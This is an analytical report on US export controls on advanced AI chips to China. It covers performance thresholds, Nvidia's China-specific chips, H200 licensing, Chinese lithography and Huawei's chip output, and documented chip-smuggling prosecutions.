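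The main threshold is 4,800 TPP, and the H100 has more than three times that. Like the old MTOPS rating, TPP is a theoretical peak that anyone can calculate from a data sheet. It doesn't measure how fast the chip reads from memory or exchanges data with other chips.

### Chips designed for the limit

The government began restricting Nvidia's best chips in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, and BIS published its general rule that October. Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 TPP and 600 gigabytes a second on its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, at 4,992 and 600. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400, and the H800, an H100 with slower links.

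| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the US rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Reached both limits of 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Reached both limits of 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

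The H800's slower links lengthen training surprisingly little. Suppose each step of a training run takes a chip a tenth of a second of arithmetic, and the chip then exchanges 10 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 0.011 seconds on an H100 and 0.025 seconds on an H800, so the whole step takes about an eighth longer on the H800. Engineers can recover some of that time. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics think tank, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips.

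In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test and began requiring a licence for any data center chip of 4,800 TPP or more. It did so because some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to its later account in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

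It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without this test, a company could have split the H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,960, which is below the 4,800 threshold. A buyer could then have wired the four together to get most of an H100's performance. Splitting the chip doesn't change its density, which is about 19.5 for the H100, with its 814 square millimetres of silicon. Under the 2023 rule, a chip of at least 1,600 TPP needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. A lower band covers chips of at least 2,400 TPP with a density of 1.6 or more, and chips of at least 1,600 TPP with a density of 3.2 or more.

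Nvidia's next Chinese chip, the H20, was just under both limits of the lower band. Its TPP is 2,368, and its density is about 2.9 because it uses as much silicon as the H100. The density test made chips for China wasteful to produce, since Nvidia used a full-sized piece of silicon to deliver 15 percent of the H100's rated performance. However, the H20 kept the fast links and could read from memory faster than an H100, and the rules restricted neither.

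American software companies had done something similar with encryption. They built products with 40-bit keys because officials would approve 40 bits, just as Nvidia built a chip of 2,368 TPP because the limit was 2,400. But chip buyers can make up for the limit by buying more chips, whereas extra copies of a 40-bit browser did not make it any safer. About seven H20s match the rated performance of one H100, though they need more electricity and networking. The weak browsers also spread to Americans, while Nvidia sold its slower chips only where the rules kept it from selling faster ones, so its American customers lost nothing.

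A chip's performance rating is harder to check than an encryption key's length, which officials could test with sample data. Contracts may forbid a factory such as TSMC to study its customers' design files. BIS warned that a designer could misstate a chip's performance, or have one factory make modest-looking pieces and another company package them into a product above the threshold. In January 2025, BIS told factories to presume that certain advanced chips are above the threshold unless the designer is on an approved list or the chip passes a simpler test, such as having few enough transistors.

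### Memory and the AI Diffusion Rule

In December 2024, BIS widened its controls on chipmaking tools and restricted high-bandwidth memory. The limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack, which every type then in production exceeded. The memory restriction targeted Chinese chip designers, who needed foreign memory for their AI chips.

A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country. About 18 close partners faced few limits, while most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly five times the estimate for GPT-4.

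The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department took another 18 months to rescind it. According to Reuters, this left a gap in which data centers spread in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips.

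BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that BIS kept a few parts of the old rule, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS dropped the control on model weights and replaced the worldwide licence with a list of particular countries. No chip factory moved during those 18 months, so the controls loosened and then tightened because of decisions in Washington.

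### Licences for the H20 and the H200

The H20 went through a similar cycle in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, although the H20 was below the published thresholds. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, which Nvidia had not reduced. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences, and the next month Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* mentions the deal as part of Huang's campaign for looser rules.

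The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal for such license applications with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

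The government set these limits to fit the companies' chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the government's limit. The MI325X, for example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, which puts it just inside both limits. The old threshold of 4,800 TPP still exists, and the H200, at more than three times that figure, still needs a licence, but officials now treat the application differently.

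The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- The sales must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users with headquarters in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
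- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

The volume limit is looser than it sounds because it counts only the chip in question, and American companies bought many H200s before moving on to newer models. Those past purchases raise the amount that China can buy. The testing condition means that the chips, which come from Taiwan, must enter the United States before going to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they arrive. An import tariff is legally safer than an export tax because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

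The physical supply chain was as concentrated in January 2026 as it had been a year earlier. Nvidia still led the market, TSMC still made the chips, and China still couldn't buy equally good chips in quantity elsewhere. But a chokepoint restricts buyers only while whoever controls it keeps it closed, and the US government chose to partly open it, as it had with supercomputers in 2002.

### Approved and delivered chips

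The House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data for the new policy on 19 November 2026. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about a quarter, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That would fill more than four clusters of 200,000 chips. Tencent got approval for 150,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, which was all they had requested. Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had requested.

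All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military, but only Tencent was on it when Commerce approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, quickly withdrawn them, and listed them again in June. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called it "astonishing" that such firms accounted for more than 30 percent of the chips. The four companies account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips. Tencent's share alone is 17 percent, which shows that being on the list did not stop a company from getting everything it asked for.

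Very few of these chips reached mainland China. By May, about 10 companies had American permission, but none had received an H200. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In November Reuters reported that several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

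Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), this covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, not only the H200. If they were all H200s sold at $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000, or 9 percent of the number approved. At that price the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales.

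The Chinese government was holding up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it worried that a flood of American chips would hurt its own chipmakers. It also cited cybersecurity. In July, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials began letting leading AI companies buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. The total may be under 200,000. The companies wanted more because they were short of computing power, particularly for training, which most still did on Nvidia chips.

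Goel, in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, cites a Financial Times report that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. This is difficult because US regulators still apply a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site in another country. Hong Kong satisfies both governments, since US export rules treat it as part of China while Chinese customs treats it as separate, but it has little spare data center space or electricity.

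On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had also stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation for diversion, and has since returned. So by late 2026 the US government was willing to license the H200, but the Chinese government and Nvidia were each blocking most deliveries. The low number of deliveries is therefore poor evidence that American controls were working.

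### Whether to sell

Huang argues that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from American competition, and that Chinese companies will come to depend on Nvidia's chips if they can buy them. Kessler made a similar case for selling the H200 in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying that the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Huang also has a commercial interest in selling to China, a market he has valued at $50 billion.

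James Lewis, a critic of chip controls who writes for CEPA, cites encryption as a precedent. He says American software makers were losing ground to foreign rivals until the encryption controls ended, and that some foreign companies advertised their encryption as free of US restrictions. The advertising is reasonable evidence of harm, but his broader claim looks overstated for the mid-1990s, when American products still dominated.

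Opponents of selling the chips mostly worry about what China could do with them. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the expert witnesses also warned against wider access, although they doubted China was about to take the lead. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money. He has a reason to want the ban lifted, but he is also well placed to know what his company lacks.

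ICLE traces much of the disagreement over the controls to how soon people expect AI to become powerful enough to change the military balance. If that happens within two or three years, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued when he defended the controls in 2025, China will not have time to build a chip industry that can replace the missing chips. If it takes ten years or more, China may have its own chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies sales and given Chinese companies a protected market. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who takes the longer view, adds that a China with no access to TSMC's chips has less to lose from a war over Taiwan.

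China's import limits suggest that Beijing agrees with Huang that Nvidia's chips would hurt Chinese chipmakers, but they also weaken his argument. In 2026, Beijing more or less let in just enough chips for its leading AI companies and reserved the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Sales on those terms help Chinese AI developers without creating much of the dependence that Huang promises. Washington's policy reversals weaken his argument too, because a company that lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July has good reason to want a second supplier.

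Thompson proposes selling the chips and tightening the controls on the machines that make them. This would protect Nvidia's revenue and give Chinese AI companies less reason to buy domestic chips. It would work only if Chinese factories can't make competitive chips without the foreign machines.

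## Can China build its own advanced chips?

Thompson's proposal to sell China the chips and withhold the chipmaking machines depends on how well the country's factories can do without those machines. At the end of 2026 Chinese factories could make AI chips, but these were slower than Nvidia's and far fewer in number. The immediate limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was a shortage of memory. The bigger long-term obstacle is lithography, the chipmaking step that is hardest to replicate.

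### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine prints a chip's dozens of layers one at a time on a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5.

EUV light is hard to produce. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) explains that an EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off the light at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 percent of it. After ten mirrors, about 3 percent (0.7<sup>10</sup>) is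 left to print the pattern, so the source has to be powerful and the mirrors nearly perfect. Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, takes months to produce them.

ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines, relies on about 5,100 suppliers, and each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The lasers come from the German company Trumpf, and the light source from Cymer, which ASML bought in 2013. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. ASML's contracts also forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV parts to anyone else, so a rival needs its own suppliers as well as its own machine.

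An industry consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but getting from there to commercial chips took until 2019 and billions of euros. TSMC, Samsung and Intel invested in ASML to keep the work going. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* points out that Nikon and Canon, which had long dominated lithography, never succeeded with EUV. A machine costs about $250 million and weighs 180 tons, and ASML makes only about 70 a year. It has never sold one to a customer in China.

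### Finer lines from older machines

Chinese factories use immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. According to Tom's Hardware, these machines print features of the 28-nanometre class in a single exposure. Names such as "28 nanometres" and "7 nanometres" are now labels for generations of technology and don't measure any particular part of the chip. To reach the 7-nanometre class, a factory uses multipatterning, which splits one layer of the chip into several exposures. If a machine can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres apart and the design needs them 40 apart, the factory prints every second line, etches it, and then prints the lines in between.

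Multipatterning is slow because a layer with four exposures takes about four times as much lithography time as a layer with one, plus extra etching and cleaning. A factory therefore needs more machines to make the same number of wafers. Multipatterning also lowers the yield, because each exposure must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure is accurate enough on 99 percent of the chips. About 90 percent of the chips (0.99<sup>10</sup>) then survive with one exposure per layer, but only about 67 percent (0.99<sup>40</sup>) with four.

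The chance that a piece of silicon has no flaws falls exponentially as its area grows. If a factory leaves an average of 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, about 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres will work, compared with about 45 percent of pieces measuring 400. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, 40 percent less silicon than the previous model, which had two of about 665.

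### Chinese lithography machines

China still depends on ASML for DUV machines. It imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, and export rules still let some factories buy one model capable of 7-nanometre production. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies were aggressively buying advanced DUV machines that the rules banned only for particular buyers. The MATCH Act would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. It would also ban servicing of the machines they already have, which may hurt them more, since those machines make all of China's advanced chips. A House committee approved the bill in April 2026, and it was still before Congress that summer.

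In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML plans to ship about 130 in 2026. Aishengna's machines need more testing and don't yet match ASML's. *Конкурент ASML*, from the Ukrainian site bin.ua, adds that some critical parts still come from Japan.

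China's EUV work is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon. The researchers have struggled most to get good enough mirrors. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

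In October 2026, the Russian report *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) described an EUV light source that a start-up, Landau Flint, had shown at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company's staff expected production to be three to five years away. The company lists an output of more than 15 watts for one of its sources, while commercial machines need hundreds. The light source is also just one of the main parts of a lithography machine, along with the mirrors and the stage that moves the wafer.

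The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China will have machines good enough for large-scale production. China's EUV prototype roughly resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began producing 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production. These dates are compatible with a working chip in 2030, because ASML also had prototypes long before its customers could use them for large-scale production.

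The method relies on a single company's history, which is a weak basis for a forecast. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the years it spent trying to make light from xenon instead of tin. It has state money, hired engineers and probably stolen documents, and better AI may speed up the research. But Chinese toolmakers have less experienced suppliers and customers than ASML had, and domestic companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist even for DUV machines. Leading Chinese academics and chip executives have proposed that an all-Chinese 7-nanometre production line reach only trial operation by 2030. That is roughly consistent with the forecast, and they want more state funding, so they have little reason to be pessimistic about what it could achieve.

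### SMIC's process and capacity

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the only Chinese company with a 7-nanometre-class factory. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's until 2030, because SMIC can increase density only slightly with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines.

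Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a plan to increase output at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave 45,000 as a conservative estimate for the end of 2025 and 60,000 for 2026.

Even the low figure is probably enough for Huawei's AI chips. A standard wafer fits about 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres. At 20,000 wafers a month and a poor yield of 20 percent, SMIC would make about 6.7 million good pieces a year, enough for more than 3 million Ascend 950s. But Huawei also needs wafers for its phones, and other companies want capacity at the same factories. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's capacity the most immediate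 constraint on replacing Nvidia, though this is probably truer for the smaller designers than for Huawei.

### Huawei's chips and their memory

Huawei has announced its AI chips through 2028. The table lists each chip's total processing performance (TPP), calculated from Epoch AI's speed figures, and the Nvidia chip that comes closest.

| Huawei chip | Date | Approximate TPP | Comparable Nvidia chip |
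|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | Half an H100 (2022) |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | Half an H100 (2022) |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | 16,000 | H100 (2022) |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 32,000 | Nearly a B200 (late 2024) |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips do arithmetic at the same speed but have different memory. Before the US government restricted foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. Huawei therefore gave the 950PR slower, more plentiful memory and designed it for the part of inference that processes the user's question, which depends less on memory speed. It keeps the HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

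Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half would be 950PRs, 430,000 would be older chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and only about 240,000 would have Chinese HBM. Together they would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output that year would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range. The 879,000 chips that the US government approved for China by May 2026 would add about as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, if all of them were H200s.

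Estimates of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's are more reliable than estimates of how many chips it makes. The US Commerce Department had said that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published that December, former US official Chris McGuire deliberately assumed that Huawei alone would make 800,000, twice the highest public estimate. He still found that Huawei would produce only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. His assumption for 2025 turned out to be about right, since Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites a count of 812,000 Huawei chips shipped. The public estimates were therefore too low by a factor of two to four. If McGuire's 2026 share were too low by as much, Huawei would still produce no more than about 16 percent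 of Nvidia's computing power that year.

The 2025 figure also overstates what China could make by itself. A teardown of Huawei's best chip that year found silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about new memory factories, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

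Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its largest planned system for 2026 links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But data has to pass through several layers of shared connections to cross the system, so performance depends heavily on the software. Huawei's overall scale is also still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

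Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors to fit more into the same area. It already uses the technique in a phone processor that it introduced in October 2026, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic two years earlier, with a much denser process.

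### Who supplies the Chinese market

Chinese chipmakers have gained a lot of their home market, but estimates of their share disagree. IDC, a market research firm, counted about 4 million AI chips shipped in China in 2025. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent and Nvidia 55 percent, down from the 95 percent Nvidia claimed before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent (678,000 chips) and Huawei's was 28 percent (572,000), according to IDC data reported in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). The other Chinese companies named in that article had 19 percent, so the total domestic share was between 47 and 66 percent, depending on how many of the remaining chips were Chinese.

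TrendForce, another research firm, expected Chinese companies to take nearly 90 percent of the high-end market in 2026, and Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero. The figures differ partly because Huang was talking about Nvidia's official sales. These were close to zero in the first half of the year, so IDC's 678,000 presumably includes chips that reached China in other ways. None of these figures measure computing power, and counting an Ascend 950 and an H200 as one chip each makes the Chinese share of computing power look larger than it is.

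### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia argues that the controls gave Chinese companies the customers they needed to become competitors. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the think tank ITIF, makes a fuller version of the argument. It says Huawei used TSMC to make its first Ascend chip in 2019, moved production to mainland China after the US restrictions, and had an improved version by 2022. But TSMC silicon kept reaching Huawei until 2024, so this example shows much less independence than ITIF suggests.

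The sales figures support Nvidia's argument better. Huawei sold about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and about four times as many in 2025, according to MERICS's *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. SMIC also benefits, because Chinese designers of advanced chips can't use TSMC. Its quarterly net profit nearly tripled in a year (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), and it can invest that money in new factories.

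The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. China founded SMEE, its first big lithography company, in 2002 as part of a state research programme and renewed the effort in 2008. It set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan set EUV as a goal. A second fund of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

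But the restrictions began before 2022, so that is the wrong year to compare with. The United States started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in September 2020. China's drive to recruit foreign chip engineers began in 2019, and Huawei turned to supporting domestic toolmakers after it lost TSMC. The controls probably did speed up these efforts, which include the EUV project. They led Huawei, China's most capable technology company, to coordinate an attempt to replace TSMC.

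The effect is also visible among lithography customers. SMEE had a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but sold none commercially, because factories could buy better ones from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use a domestic lithography machine in its factories. By 2025, SMIC could not buy ASML's newest machines and was testing a domestic one.

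Controls on tools and on chips affect output differently, however. A ban on Nvidia chips raises demand for Huawei's, but Huawei can't meet the demand it already has. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. More demand therefore mostly raises prices, and the 950PR's price has reportedly risen about 20 percent. The controls on memory and machines reduce how many chips Huawei can make, whatever buyers will pay. Reuters' sources in the Shenzhen project said the restrictions had slowed China for years and constrained Huawei's advanced chip production. They were in a good position to know and had no obvious reason to overstate the controls' effect.

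This is why some opponents of the chip controls still support the tool controls. ITIF wants to keep the restrictions on advanced lithography machines, and says it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish". CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls can slow and disrupt Huawei and SMIC but can't stop them.

The best test of whether Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei would be to see what happens when Huawei's customers can freely buy Nvidia chips. The bank Bernstein forecast both cases for 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Without the H200, Huawei would have 55 to 60 percent of the Chinese market by value and Nvidia 8 percent. With it, Huawei would have 45 to 48 percent and Nvidia 30 to 35 percent. Huang could cite this as evidence that selling chips hurts Huawei, but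 Huawei could also sell the same amount in both cases if the H200 made the market about a quarter larger. H200 sales would then add to China's computing power without taking orders from Huawei.

Beijing limited H200 imports after Washington approved them, so Huawei was never tested against open competition from Nvidia. Useful evidence would be Huawei's order backlog while Chinese companies can buy freely, or its output once its memory shortage ends. If Huawei still sells everything it makes when memory is plentiful, its production will depend on its factories, not on whether Nvidia can compete. If it has unsold chips, Huang's argument will be much stronger. The controls on chips and on chipmaking machines could then work against each other, because the chip controls would pay for the factories that the machine controls are meant to hold back.

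### What a copy of the design is worth

A foreign programmer who wanted strong encryption in the 1980s needed only the published DES standard and a computer. The basic method of EUV lithography is also public, described in decades of research papers. People have carried some of the secret parts to China, and the law has contained this knowledge about as poorly as it contained PGP. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support.

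Knowing how advanced chips are made does not by itself let a country make them. The Shenzhen team had former ASML engineers, real ASML parts and years of state funding, but its machine had still not produced a chip. Someone has to polish the mirrors, keep the light source running for months and learn why a wafer failed, and reading about this work is a poor substitute for practice. One working machine may also not be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese factories could want more than 100 a year, which is more than ASML makes.

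Software is the exception. Nvidia's chips are easier to use because its programming system, CUDA, is mature, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers. But by April 2026, DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. Every company that has to use Ascend chips finds faults in CANN that Huawei can fix, and Huawei can send each fix to all its customers at almost no cost, as the encryption companies could.

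Better software only raises the share of a chip's rated speed that users get. If Huawei's chips went from 20 percent of their rated speed to 40 percent while Nvidia's stayed the same, the useful computing power from Huawei's 2026 output would double but still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

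## How much do smuggled chips weaken the controls?

Chinese companies that can't get enough chips from Huawei have also bought smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of this, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

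Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all AI computing power in China. Nobody has counted these chips, so the estimate starts from what prosecutors and journalists have and haven't found.

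### Three large cases

In November 2025 a Houston-area man, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, a shell with almost no assets, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. The local US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from an American supplier. About $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch AI counts the chips that reached China as 1,776, or about $28,000 each. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers back to China. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, about three months before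 Hsu's arrest. His sentencing was set for 18 February 2026.

The second case is more than 15 times as large. In March 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, a company sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor. The company is not a defendant. Prosecutors say the three sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room to store or use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The only specific figure the indictment gives for servers reaching China is $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

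The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The indictment accuses him of helping to stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, when the real ones had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty, that the sales manager is a fugitive, and that there have been nine indictments in Taiwan over newer Nvidia chips. The co-founder's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

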